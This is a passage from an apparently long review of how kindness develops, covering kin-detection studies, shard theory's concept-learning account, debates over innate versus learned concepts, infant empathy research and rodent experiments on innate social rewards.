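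Some ordinary explanations fit less well. Years with a sibling didn't predict how generous participants considered themselves in general, though they should have if close families simply made people more generous. Only years with an opposite-sex sibling were associated with stronger moral opposition to incest. If long periods together were a sign of a conservative home, years with a same-sex sibling should have been too, although that comparison had just 30 people.

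The evidence that the two cues have separate effects is weaker. Only older siblings could have had both, and 84 per cent of the 128 pairs in the main test had the newborn cue, so the comparison depends on about 20 pairs without it. The researchers also did not ask what participants had seen. They inferred the newborn cue when a participant had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain they shared a biological mother.

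Conscious belief about kinship complicates the connection to kindness. Lieberman and colleagues found that time together still predicted helping toward older step-siblings and adoptive siblings, whom participants knew to be unrelated, but this finding rests on 22 pairs. In the larger sample of younger siblings, belief about kinship predicted helping after controlling for time together (a correlation of 0.29), while time together predicted it only weakly after controlling for belief (0.12). For sexual aversion, time together was the stronger predictor. Knowing that someone is your brother may therefore affect how much you help him in a way that the two cues do not capture.

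### Unrelated children who grew up together

Siblings normally share both genes and a home, so unrelated children who grew up together are the most informative cases. In the kibbutzim, Israel's collective communities, children of about the same age used to eat, sleep and study together in a separate children's house. Joseph Shepher studied 2,769 marriages among people from this system. According to *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015), only 14 of the couples came from the same peer group, but the abstract of Shepher's 1971 paper, as reproduced by PsychTable, gives the number as zero.

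Even a count as low as 14 could arise by chance, because a person has few possible partners in a small group. Suppose each young adult could choose from 4 people in their own group and 800 elsewhere. If they chose at random, about 0.5 per cent would marry within the group, which is about the same as 14 out of 2,769. These numbers of partners are invented, but Shor reports that John Hartung's 1985 reanalysis of the real data found a rate close to what chance would produce.

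Some families in northern Taiwan adopted a young girl and raised her to marry their son. *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (Shor and Simchai, 2009) summarises Arthur Wolf's study of more than 14,000 marriages there. Couples who first met on their wedding day had 25 per cent more children than couples who had grown up together, who divorced 2.5 times as often. The younger the girl was when she was adopted, the fewer children the couple tended to have and the more often they divorced. These effects were strongest when she was adopted before the age of three. In a Lebanese village where men often married a cousin they had grown up with, Justine McCabe found that these marriages produced 23 per cent fewer children than others and were four times as likely to end in divorce.

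These cases come closer to an experiment than the questionnaires do, because adults decided where the children lived. The effect of age at adoption is especially useful, since a general dislike of arranged marriage would not produce it. But earlier adoption might also have harmed a girl more, or her new family might have treated her worse than their son. Wolf considered such explanations and rejected them. Shor and Simchai point out that the couples still had quite a few children, so the results may show reduced attraction rather than aversion.

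Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 people who had grown up in the communal system. More than half described strong or moderate attraction to at least one of their peers, and almost none described aversion. Most had not acted on the attraction, often because they feared an affair would damage the group. This is good evidence against the claim that growing up together regularly produces disgust, but weaker evidence against a milder effect, because the researchers did not measure attraction to people outside the group for comparison.

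A 2012 survey by Lieberman and Thalma Lobel had only 49 participants from kibbutzim. Men found sex with a female peer less appealing the longer they had lived with her, but women showed the opposite pattern, which Westermarck's hypothesis does not predict. Shor also reports that participants felt far more negative about sex with a sibling than with a peer, although they had spent more time with their peers. This is a problem for the 2007 model too, because a whole childhood together should bring the kinship index for a peer close to that for a sibling. Its defenders could reply that the brain counts only years under the care of the same parents, but they would need evidence for that narrower cue.

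*Beyond Westermarck* proposes two other mechanisms and argues that either can account for both the kibbutz and the Taiwanese marriage data. One is based on sharing a mother figure, and in the other, people compare others with their own mother's traits. The marriage records alone are not enough to choose between these proposals, because the children shared a good deal besides a home.

### Checking kin detection against the requirements

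The kin-detection model is strongest on which experiences matter, since it identifies two and predicts who will have each. The timing is less clear. In the 2007 questionnaires, total years together mostly predicted the outcomes better than the age at which living together began, but in Taiwan the first three years seem to have mattered most. The model also offers an explanation for some individual differences, predicting, for example, that step-siblings who met as toddlers will feel more like siblings than those who met at 15.

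Lieberman and colleagues give part of a learning rule. The newborn cue sets the kinship index high at once, and without that cue the index rises slowly over years of living together. They do not say what changes in the brain over those years, or how a year spent partly apart would affect the index.

The source of concepts and the link are mostly missing from the model. To use the newborn cue, a child has to recognise her mother, recognise that her mother is caring for a baby, and later connect that baby with the ten-year-old she lives with. The model attributes these steps to "monitoring circuitry", which is a placeholder until someone describes how the circuitry carries them out.

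The model does not include innate rewards. A high kinship index makes people help more, but it could do so by making a sibling's happiness rewarding, making a sibling's pain unpleasant or creating a sense of duty. Any of these could lead someone to do favours or offer a kidney, so the study shows whom people help but not whether they do it out of kindness.

The model also does not specify a neural circuit. The evidence for a single index is that helping and aversion show a similar pattern, but two separate circuits that used the same cues in the same way would also produce that pattern. Better evidence would be a brain signal that rose with both cues, together with an injury or drug that altered the signal and changed both how willing people were to help a sibling and how they felt about incest.

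## Where do the concepts behind values come from?

A child can find her brother's pain unpleasant only if her brain represents his pain in some form. To care how a friend feels, she has to recognise the friend as the same person over time, with feelings that can differ from her own. Shard theory holds that predictive learning supplies these concepts, but many developmental psychologists think infants are born with some of them.

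### How prediction could build a concept of pain

Pope and Turner illustrate their theory with an imaginary baby and some juice. At first the baby has little more than reflexes and an inherited circuit that rewards sugar in the mouth. When the baby happens to get some juice, the reward strengthens whatever came just before, such as reaching for the thing in front of it. Meanwhile its brain keeps predicting what it will see and feel next, and so gradually builds a concept of juice as something that still exists when out of sight. Reward can then strengthen plans about juice, such as crawling back to where it was. Pope and Turner did not base this timeline on observations of infants.

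A concept of someone else's pain would take more steps to form. A baby might first learn that a certain face, voice and smell go together, which lets her recognize a person and expect that person to come back. She might then learn that people start moving by themselves and reach for things, which helps her predict where a hand will go. Later she would learn that some of what people do depends on something she can't see.

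Suppose her brother is upset a fifth of the time. When he is upset, he pushes away an offered toy nine times in ten, and otherwise one time in ten. If she ignores his state, her best guess is always that he will take the toy, and she is wrong 26 per cent of the time. If she keeps track of whether he is upset, she is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Her errors alone can teach her to track this hidden state. Doing so also helps her predict whether he will cling to their mother or scream when someone touches his arm, so a single concept of "upset" improves many predictions.

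At this point she has a concept of a state that affects behaviour, but perhaps not of a feeling. Her own experience might help. If her brain predicted what someone with a grazed knee would do by reusing its representation of her own grazed knee, her concept of that person's pain would include something of what pain is like. This is the most speculative step, because a good enough predictor might not need to reuse its own experience.

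The 2022 template puts concepts before values because credit assignment can strengthen only thoughts that a child actually has. If the girl hugs her brother before she understands that he is in pain, a reward might strengthen "hug whatever makes that noise", but it cannot strengthen "do something about his pain". The order need not be strict. A crude concept may be enough for crude concern, and rewards also affect what a child pays attention to, and therefore which concepts she learns.

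### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

The template also assumes that the brain doesn't already contain these concepts at birth. Steven Byrnes defends a version of this assumption in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised January 2026). He says a part of the brain learns from scratch if its signals at first help the animal no more often than chance and become useful only through learning during the animal's life. He thinks more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume learns this way, including the whole cortex, the outer part that deals with perception, language and planning. The main exceptions are the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which work from birth.

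Byrnes thinks genes give the cortex its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns at each age, so it is not a blank slate. The large-scale wiring carries signals from the eyes to the visual areas, for example. But genes leave the fine connections between neighbouring cells more or less random, and experience has to turn those into concepts.

Byrnes's evidence is mostly indirect. He cites Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who claimed in 2023 that the cortex does not control a newborn's eye, face, head and limb movements, and takes over only gradually during the first year and beyond. If so, a newborn's abilities are little evidence of what the cortex contains. Byrnes also argues that areas of the cortex with very different jobs are built in much the same way, which makes sense if they run similar learning algorithms on different inputs. His main reason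 for confidence, though, is that the hypothesis has helped him explain many other facts about the brain. That is weaker evidence for everyone else, because a satisfying explanation can still be wrong.

A commenter on the essay raised a difficulty. Researchers have found cells that respond to lines at particular angles in the visual cortex of animals whose eyelids had been kept closed since birth. Byrnes suggests in his notes that the cortex might learn from waves of activity that pass across the retina before birth, as if they were sights. This would save the hypothesis but make it less informative about values. If genes can arrange the data the cortex learns from, a learned concept can be nearly as predictable as an inherited one.

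### The genome is too small for a wiring list

Byrnes also appeals to the size of the genome. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, gives the calculation in full. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, and the whole genome carries about 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A full list of connections would therefore need

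10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every letter described wiring. The small worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome has room to list every connection.

Researchers disagree about whether humans can inherit concepts. Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, concludes that the genome contains rules for wiring the brain, and that most animal behaviour depends more on these rules than on learning. For example, a colt can walk within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' type of burrow. Byrnes replies that people who argue this way treat the brain as one thing, when the innate behaviour could come from the brainstem while the cortex learns from scratch.

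Still, a short programme can specify a large structure. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. *Constructive connectomics*, a 2022 paper on how nerve fibres find their targets, estimates that a simple list of the mouse brain's connections would take up roughly 10 terabytes, but notes that this overstates the information needed, because the list allows for far too many wirings.

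In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small set of rules could specify something closer to a concept than a grid is. They trained an artificial neural network with about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits. A second network, with only about 2,000 adjustable numbers, served as its genome. The small network took the labels of any two neurons in the large one and calculated how strong the connection between them should be. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the small one to the result, rebuilt the large one from the small one and repeated the process. They then tested a rebuilt network without training it further.

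| Task | How much smaller the "genome" was | Correct before further training | Correct with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, so the rebuilt networks could recognise categories from the start. The size of the genome therefore does not rule out an inherited concept of, say, a person in pain, though it does limit how many concepts a genome could specify individually.

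Tests on new tasks suggest which concepts would be worth inheriting. The digit genome slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothes. When Shuvaev and colleagues moved from photographs to house numbers, inheriting the first two layers of the network helped, but inheriting the last two, which are closest to the particular categories, made learning worse than a random start. If brains are similar, selection would gain most from building in general features, or specific ones that stay much the same for many generations, such as a baby's cry. It would gain less from building in what missing a concert means to a friend, because that has changed.

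### Core knowledge and innate cues

Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, argues that infants inherit several narrow systems of "core knowledge" about objects, places, numbers, agents and social partners. The system for agents would lead a baby to expect people to act for goals before learning this from watching them.

Much of the evidence comes from how long infants look at things. Babies a few months old tend to look longer when a ball seems to have passed through a solid wall than when the wall stops it. But by Byrnes's count, even a three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds, which is a lot of time to learn about solid objects. Experiments on newly hatched chicks avoid this problem because researchers can control everything a chick has seen. Chicks with almost no visual experience seem to keep track of an object after it goes behind a screen. That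 is good evidence that evolution can build in such knowledge, but it may not carry over to human babies, who don't have to walk and feed themselves within days as chicks do.

A concept can also be partly inherited and partly learned. Zador gives the example of cells in a rat's hippocampus that become active when the rat is in a particular place. They form a map the first time a pup explores outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate. But the rat has to learn the map of each new place. A child might similarly inherit a readiness to represent people as agents with feelings, and learn from experience what each person feels and why.

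An inherited cue could be much simpler than a concept and still lead to one. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes a computer model that Ullman, Harari and Dorfman published in 2012. It starts with a detector for events in which one thing makes another move. In a baby's surroundings the mover is often a hand, so the model learns to recognise hands. If it also has a way to find faces and eyes, it can learn to tell which way people are looking, because people tend to look at what their hands are doing. Byrnes could accept a detector like this in the brainstem, and Spelke's opponents would hardly call it knowledge of agents. So the two sides are closer than their slogans suggest, and differ mainly over how much is innate.

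### Training models on what infants see and hear

If general learning can build concepts from ordinary childhood experience, a computer model with few built-in assumptions should be able to learn something from recordings of that experience. The best-known set of recordings is SAYCam, which has about 400 hours of video and sound from head cameras that three children wore between the ages of about 6 and 32 months.

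In 2020 Emin Orhan and colleagues trained a network on the pictures alone to identify which stretch of the recordings each picture came from. According to *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026), the network learned to represent high-level visual categories, although none of the pictures were labeled. A later project found that the order of infants' experiences also helps such learning.

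In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 61 hours of recordings from one child between 6 and 25 months old, about 1 per cent of his waking hours. The model learned to match still pictures with the words people said at the same moment. It learned many of the links between words and things in the child's daily life, and could apply some of the words to examples it had not seen before. A fairly general learning system can therefore learn some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience, without an inherited concept for each word.

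Vong and Lake extended this work in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025). They used automatic transcription, which gave them seven times as much data and a separate training set for each of the three SAYCam children. A newer collection, BabyView, has more than 800 hours of recordings from 31 children. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), which uses BabyView, says that models can learn to connect words with objects from such recordings, but that how robust and general this learning is remains an open question.

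One difficulty is that adults often talk about things the child is not looking at. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, describe the speech in such recordings as sparse and poorly timed with what the child sees. Their model divides the scene into candidate objects, then follows each one for a short period around the words. This builds in some of what Spelke attributes to infants, though the fact that engineers build in a bias does not show that children have one. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) uses another model, X-CLIP, to discard clips whose words and pictures match poorly. X-CLIP learned from far more data than any infant receives, so this filtering gives the new model help that a child does not have.

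Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2025 that the differences between how these models train and how children learn undermine any conclusions about children. For example, a model can go over the same recordings many times in shuffled order, whereas a child lives through each moment once. His argument seems too strong if the conclusion is only that the recordings contain enough information to learn some words, but it is a serious objection to the further claim that children learn those words in the same way.

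For kindness, the larger gap is that the models have succeeded mostly with things a camera can see, such as balls and cots. These successes do not show that a model can learn what disappointment is, or that one person can want what another dislikes. Head cameras also miss some of what the child learns from. They record her brother crying over his knee, but not how her own knee felt when she fell the day before.

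### When do children understand other people?

Infants seem to understand goals earlier than they understand most feelings. In experiments Amanda Woodward published in 1998, six-month-olds watched a hand reach for one of two toys until they lost interest. Woodward then switched the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand reached to the same place for the other toy than when it reached to a new place for the same toy. They did not show this pattern when a rod was used instead of a hand. They apparently understood the hand's reach as directed at a particular toy.

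Experience with reaching may help infants understand other people's goals. In 2005 Jessica Sommerville and colleagues gave three-month-olds sticky mittens that let them pick up toys. Only the infants who had already used the mittens responded to another person's reaching much as Woodward's older infants had. But in 2019 Shari Liu and colleagues, including Spelke, found that three-month-olds with no such practice could also treat a reach as aimed at an object if the object visibly changed when the hand touched it. Learning to reach may therefore improve an understanding of goals that infants already have.

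By about their first birthday, babies use other people's expressions to decide what to do. In a 1985 experiment, James Sorce and colleagues put one-year-olds at the edge of an apparent drop covered with glass. Fourteen of 19 crossed when their mother looked happy, and none of 17 crossed when she looked afraid. A baby could do this by treating a frightened face as a sign of danger, without thinking about what her mother feels.

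An experiment by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik (1997) is better evidence that children understand what someone else wants. An adult acted delighted by broccoli and disgusted by crackers, then asked the child for some food. Fourteen-month-olds mostly gave her the crackers, which they liked themselves. Eighteen-month-olds more often gave her the broccoli. A child needs this ability to comfort someone who wants something the child wouldn't want.

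### Does comforting wait for a sense of self?

The ability to tell oneself from other people also comes in degrees. Newborns turn toward a stranger's finger on their cheek more than toward their own hand, so they have some sense of their own body from the start. Most children don't recognise themselves in a mirror until they are about 18 to 24 months old. The usual test is to mark the child's face without her noticing and see whether she touches her own face when she sees her reflection.

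The psychologist Doris Bischof-Köhler thought that a child needs this later ability to feel concern. Without it, she argued, a child may catch someone's distress but cannot tell that it belongs to the other person. In one of her experiments, an adult's teddy bear lost an arm and the adult began to grieve over it. Nearly all the children who tried to help could recognise themselves in a mirror. Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues trained mothers to record how their children reacted to other people's distress. In 1992 they reported that comforting, helping and sharing became more common and more varied during the second year, and that there was some connection with self-recognition.

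This fits the claim that concepts come first, but children improve at many things in the second year, including walking over to someone and fetching a toy. A child who develops quickly might pass the mirror test and comfort people early without one ability depending on the other. The evidence would be more convincing if teaching children to recognise themselves made them comfort people more.

Zahn-Waxler's later work also complicates the order. In 2011 she, Ronit Roth-Hanania and Maayan Davidov reported that babies of 8 to 10 months already looked concerned when someone was hurt, and seemed to try to work out what was wrong. Davidov and colleagues then followed infants from 3 months of age, and reported in 2021 that they already showed signs of concern at that age. In both studies the infants seldom became very upset themselves, though they should have if they could not tell another person's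 distress from their own.

A worried face at three months might be concern, interest in an unusual noise, or an inherited response to crying, and babies this young do very little to help. These findings therefore don't show that children act on other people's pain before they have any concept of it, which would count against the template. They do count against a simple version of the template, in which a child completes her concept of suffering before she begins to care. It seems more likely that an early response to distress directs her attention to people who are hurt, and that her concern becomes more accurate as she learns what is wrong with them.

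Research on helping supports this gradual picture. Margarita Svetlova, Sara Nichols and Celia Brownell (2010) found that 18-month-olds readily handed an adult an object she was trying to reach, but needed many more hints before they brought a blanket to an adult who was cold. Thirty-month-olds needed fewer hints. Children helped with goals earlier than with feelings, as we would expect if they need the concept of a goal or a feeling before they can give that kind of help.

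### Would different children learn the same concepts?

If children learn their concepts, we need to explain why so many of them end up with similar ideas of pain, even though they have different families and, on Byrnes's account, their brains start out with different fine wiring. One possible explanation is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021. According to this hypothesis, some summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that very different learners will find them.

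Wentworth's standard example is a gas. It has far too many molecules for anyone to track, but someone across the room needs to know little more than its temperature and pressure to predict how it will affect them. In the same way, a brother with a broken arm is an enormously complicated system, but one fact about him may account for most of what he does next:

P(what he does next | everything about him) ≈ P(what he does next | he is in pain)

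If this is roughly true, once a child knows that her brother is in pain, the other details don't help her predict what he will do. Any child who gets good at predicting her brother is then likely to form something like the concept "in pain". The same rewards could therefore produce similar values in children with different upbringings, and an account of kindness would not have to assume an inherited concept of pain or nearly identical childhoods.

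The hypothesis is more convincing for gases than for feelings. Whether a summary is good depends on what the learner wants to predict. A child who only wants to know whether her game is about to be interrupted can make do with the concept "noisy". People in different cultures also divide up the emotions somewhat differently. Pain may be an easy case because its causes and effects are regular, while shame or disappointment may vary much more. A modest test would be to train separate models on recordings of different children and compare the concepts the models form.

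Even if every child formed the same concept of pain, it could involve different neurons in each brain, so an inherited circuit would still need some way to locate it. Having the concept also doesn't make anyone kind, since a bully who enjoys making other children cry needs it too.

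## Which social rewards are innate?

A bully and a kind child can have the same concept of pain, so a reward-based account has to explain the difference between them by what each has found rewarding. Some of those rewards must be innate, because learned reinforcers depend on earlier rewards.

Sweet taste is a good example of how to show that a reward is innate. Newborns relax and suck when sugar touches their tongues, before they could have learned anything about it. Sugar also strengthens the behaviour that came just before it. In 1966 Einar Siqueland and Lewis Lipsitt gave newborns sugar water when they turned their heads toward a touch on the cheek, and the babies began to turn more often. Finally, changing the brain circuit changes the behaviour. When researchers switch on the neurons for sweet taste in a thirsty mouse, it licks more at plain water.

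An innate social reward should likewise work before any relevant learning, strengthen whatever behaviour precedes it, and depend on a circuit that affects behaviour when researchers alter it. Many candidates meet only part of this test. A baby blinks at a bright light without learning to, but that doesn't make the light a reward. In 1980, Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer found that babies under three days old change the rhythm of their sucking to hear their mother's voice instead of another woman's. The voice strengthens behaviour, but the babies had heard it for months in the womb, so they may have learned to prefer it. A circuit can also produce an action such as grooming directly, without rewarding it.

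The end of something unpleasant, such as the sound of crying, can be a reward too.

### What researchers call a social reward

Researchers use the term "social reward" for so many things that two studies of it may have little in common. *Defining Social Reward*, by Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues, reviewed 384 experiments that used the term, with 42,118 human and animal subjects in total. In human studies, the term can mean a smile, an attractive face, a sign of approval or the chance to share something with another person. In rodent studies, it usually means play, grooming or huddling. Some researchers measure the reward by brain activity, others by how much people will pay for it or how often an animal will press a lever to get it.

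Human studies rely heavily on pictures, while animal studies mostly use live companions. A person looking at a photograph of a smiling stranger gets no touch, smell or reply, so a result from photographs may not apply to huddling mice. The review left out work that used only similar terms, such as "social incentive", so the full range of meanings may be wider than the review found.

Researchers disagree about which social rewards are innate. Some think none are, and babies come to like people because people bring food and shelter. Others, as Stijovic and colleagues report, think humans are born preferring certain things, such as happy faces and touch. Both views predict that a one-year-old will enjoy a hug, so evidence to decide between them has to come from studies of very young animals, unusual upbringings or the brain circuits involved.

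### Company and touch

The need for company has one of the best-studied circuits. Liu, Rahman and colleagues in Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days and then reunited them (*A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, 2025). The longer the mice had been alone, the more contact they sought, and an hour together was enough to satisfy them, much as hunger grows without food and fades after a meal.

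The researchers recorded neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain that also helps control hunger and thirst. Some neurons were active while a mouse was alone and fell silent when a companion arrived. Others did the reverse. The researchers then made each group sensitive to light so that they could switch it on or off.

| Neurons | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Active when alone | Switched on in mice that had company | The mice sought more contact, and avoided the chamber where the light came on |
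| Active when alone | Switched off in isolated mice | The mice sought less contact when reunited |
| Active when reunited | Switched on | Isolated mice sought less contact, and mice preferred the chamber where the light came on |
| Active when reunited | Switched off during a reunion | The mice did not seek more contact |

The circuit clearly affects behaviour. The choice of chamber suggests that activity in the first group is unpleasant and in the second pleasant, though a mouse can like where it is without learning anything lasting from it. Reunions also released dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain learn from reward.

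Mice seem to detect company mainly by touch. Sisters separated for three days by a perforated divider could hear and smell each other, but afterwards they sought about as much contact as mice that had been completely alone. Isolated mice sought less contact with other mice after 30 trips through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, but not after trips through a bare tunnel. The cloth also quieted more than 90 per cent of the neurons that were active in isolation. Isolated mice from a second strain, which had a weaker need for company, did not prefer the cloth tunnel.

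These experiments don't rule out earlier learning, because the mice were adults that had grown up in a nest, where touch came with milk and warmth. Rat pups provide better evidence. In the 1980s Regina Sullivan, Michael Leon and colleagues stroked pups a few days old while the pups smelled an unfamiliar odour, and the pups later moved toward that odour. Blocking noradrenaline, a chemical signal in the brain, prevented the learning. Stroking therefore comes close to passing the whole test. But Sullivan and colleagues reported in 2000 that a mild electric shock can also make very young pups prefer an odour, so stroking may work at that age because it is stimulating, whether or not it is pleasant.

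In Harry Harlow's experiments in the 1950s, infant monkeys spent most of their time clinging to a cloth "mother" even when a wire one supplied the milk. This is evidence against the idea that soft contact is rewarding only because it comes with food.

The need for company is different from kindness, because a cloth tunnel can partly satisfy it. If the girl hugs her brother only because hugs feel good, a soft blanket might do nearly as well. But the need could still contribute to kindness indirectly, by keeping a child close to people whose feelings she can learn about.

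### Faces and smiles

Human babies attend to faces almost from birth. In 1975 Carolyn Goren and colleagues moved cards in front of 40 newborns with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned further to follow a simple drawing of a face than to follow the same features scrambled. Mark Johnson and colleagues found a similar preference in 1991. Johnson and John Morton proposed that babies inherit a rough template, something like two dark blobs above a third, which draws their attention to faces while a slower system learns what particular faces look like.

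Other researchers doubt that the template is specifically for faces. Viola Macchi Cassia, Chiara Turati and Francesca Simion reported in 2004 that newborns prefer patterns with more features in the top half, and showed no preference for a normal face over an equally top-heavy scrambled one. But Teresa Farroni and colleagues found in 2005 that the preference for a face-like pattern disappeared when they swapped its light and dark areas. A template for dark eyes on lighter skin would predict this result, but a general preference for top-heavy patterns would not.

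Even nine minutes leaves some time for learning, so Vincent Reid and colleagues tested babies before birth. They shone three dots of light through the mother's abdomen and reported in 2017 that third-trimester fetuses turned toward the dots more often when they were arranged like a face than when the same arrangement was upside down. Anne Scheel and colleagues criticized the study's methods the following year.

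Studies of monkeys raised without seeing faces have given conflicting results. Yoichi Sugita raised infant monkeys for 6 to 24 months without letting them see a face, and reported in 2008 that they still preferred pictures of faces to pictures of objects. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised in a similar way looked mostly at hands and did not develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces.

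All of these experiments measured attention, and attending to something is weaker than finding it rewarding. Newborns also look at high-contrast edges, so their attention to faces doesn't show that faces can reward them for being kind. An attraction to faces could simply give a child many examples from which to learn about people.

Evidence that smiles are an innate reward is even weaker. Farroni and colleagues found in 2007 that newborns looked longer at a happy face than at a fearful one, but those babies had already spent a day or more among smiling adults. Harriet Rheingold and colleagues showed in 1959 that three-month-olds made more sounds when an adult answered each one with a smile, a clucking noise and a light touch. The adult's response seems to have acted as a reward, but any of its three parts could have caused the increase, and by three months a baby has seen thousands of smiles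 while being fed and cuddled.

The friend's smile in CHAI's example of shard theory may therefore be a learned reinforcer. This wouldn't damage the theory much, since a learned reinforcer can also strengthen the decision to tell a joke. But the explanation would have to begin earlier, with whatever made smiles rewarding.

### Care of young

Caring for a baby is closer to kindness than seeking company is, because the carer acts on another animal's needs. Virgin female mice often look after pups, while virgin males often attack them, as *A Scientometric Approach to Review the Role of the Medial Preoptic Area* describes. A small part of the hypothalamus affects both responses. *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* reviews experiments from Dulac's laboratory on neurons there that produce galanin, a signalling molecule. Destroying these neurons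 severely impaired care in both sexes, and switching them on stopped virgin males from attacking pups.

*Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* (Logeman, Horvath and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from the same laboratory, examined why mothers are especially attentive. A neighbouring group of neurons became active in mothers when pups arrived in their cage, but not in fathers or virgins. Activating these neurons with a drug made seven virgin females retrieve pups and build nests sooner, and crouch over the pups for longer. Silencing them in mothers had little effect, probably because mothers have other means of producing the same care.

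The researchers also traced part of the change to prolactin, a hormone that is high in nursing mothers. Prolactin appears to make the neurons produce receptors for oxytocin, another hormone involved in maternal care. In brain slices, a drug that mimics oxytocin excited these neurons in tissue from mothers but not from virgins.

An innate response can first appear in adulthood, when hormones alter a circuit that genes set up long before. Fathers and virgin females also look after pups, so not all care depends on the hormones of motherhood. This is relevant to adoptive parents, although nobody has done equivalent experiments on the human hypothalamus.

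These circuit experiments don't show whether pups are rewarding, because the neurons could make a mouse fetch a pup without reinforcing the behaviour that led to the fetching. In 1969 W. E. Wilsoncroft reported that mother rats would repeatedly press a bar when each press delivered a pup. The pups were evidently a reward for those mothers, but the mothers already had experience of caring for young. Nobody has shown both that animals without such experience learn new behaviour to get pups and that the galanin neurons are responsible.

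### Avoiding harm to others

Relief of another's distress is the candidate most relevant to the girl's hug. It is also the hardest to isolate, because a helpful act usually brings the helper other rewards too. *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior* (2026) separates several possible rewards for helping: relief from the helper's own tension, contact with the animal it has helped, and the helping itself. In the girl's case, these would be the end of an unpleasant noise, the hug, and her brother's recovery.

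*Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues, 2020) tested whether rats would change their behaviour to avoid hurting a neighbour. Each rat could press either of two levers for the same sugar pellet, and most came to prefer one. The researchers then wired the preferred lever to give a rat in the next compartment a one-second foot shock. Before the test, most of the rats had received four such shocks themselves.

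| What happened | Rats | Rats that clearly switched levers |
|---|---|---|
| The preferred lever shocked the neighbour | 24 | 9 |
| No lever shocked the neighbour | 14 | 1 |
| The neighbour got shocks regardless of which lever the rat pressed | 8 | 0 |
| The preferred lever shocked the neighbour, but gave two pellets instead of one | 7 | 3 |
| The preferred lever shocked the neighbour, but gave three pellets instead of one | 11 | 0 |
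| The preferred lever shocked the neighbour, and the rat had never had a shock itself | 14 | 2 |

When the rats' choice of lever did not affect the shocks, they saw just as much distress but did not switch. Seeing distress must therefore have acted like a punishment for the particular choice that caused it. Some rats gave up one pellet to avoid harming the neighbour, but none gave up two.

The rats that had never been shocked are the most informative about innateness. As a group, they did not significantly change their preference, and in the first session they pressed the harmful lever more than the rats that had been shocked. Perhaps a rat that has squeaked in pain associates squeaks with pain, so another rat's squeak later acts as a learned punishment. Alternatively, painful experience may strengthen an inherited response without creating it. People born unable to feel pain are roughly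 comparable to the rats that had never been shocked.

Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues also injected rats with a drug that temporarily silenced the anterior cingulate cortex, an area that contains neurons active both when a rat is in pain and when it sees another rat in pain. The treated rats avoided the harmful lever less than rats given salt water. They could apparently still change levers for extra food, but that test included only 13 animals.

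This is good evidence that the cingulate contributes to harm avoidance, but weak evidence that harm avoidance is innate. The cingulate is part of the cortex, which Byrnes thinks learns from scratch, so silencing it might remove a response the rat had learned. The experiment also can't show that any rat cared about its neighbour. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* accepts that rodents catch one another's distress, but leaves open whether they understand that the distress belongs to someone else.

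### Tending unconscious companions

Several studies in 2025 described mice that tend unconscious companions. Cao, Liu and colleagues put mice with an anaesthetised cagemate (*Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, 2025). The mice groomed it, licked its eyes and, most of all, pulled repeatedly at its tongue with their teeth. The unconscious mouse got back on its feet sooner than one left alone, and the experimenters also sped up recovery by pinching the tongue.

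*Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the tongue-pulling removed an object from the unconscious mouse's mouth 80 per cent of the time. Whit Tao, one of the researchers, said in OPB's *Lab mice may give 'first aid' to unconscious mates* (2025) that the behaviour must be instinctual, because the mice had never met an unconscious mouse before.

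That argument rules out practice at reviving companions, but not other learning. These mice had groomed others all their lives and knew how a companion normally responds. The behaviour could also be instinctual but unrelated to reviving. Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, points out that in the study by Sun, Zhang and colleagues the unconscious mice lay on their backs, while the "sleeping" mice that got little attention lay on their bellies. Mice rarely lie on their backs, and that posture and an open mouth might be enough to trigger ordinary grooming, including the removal of anything stuck in the mouth.

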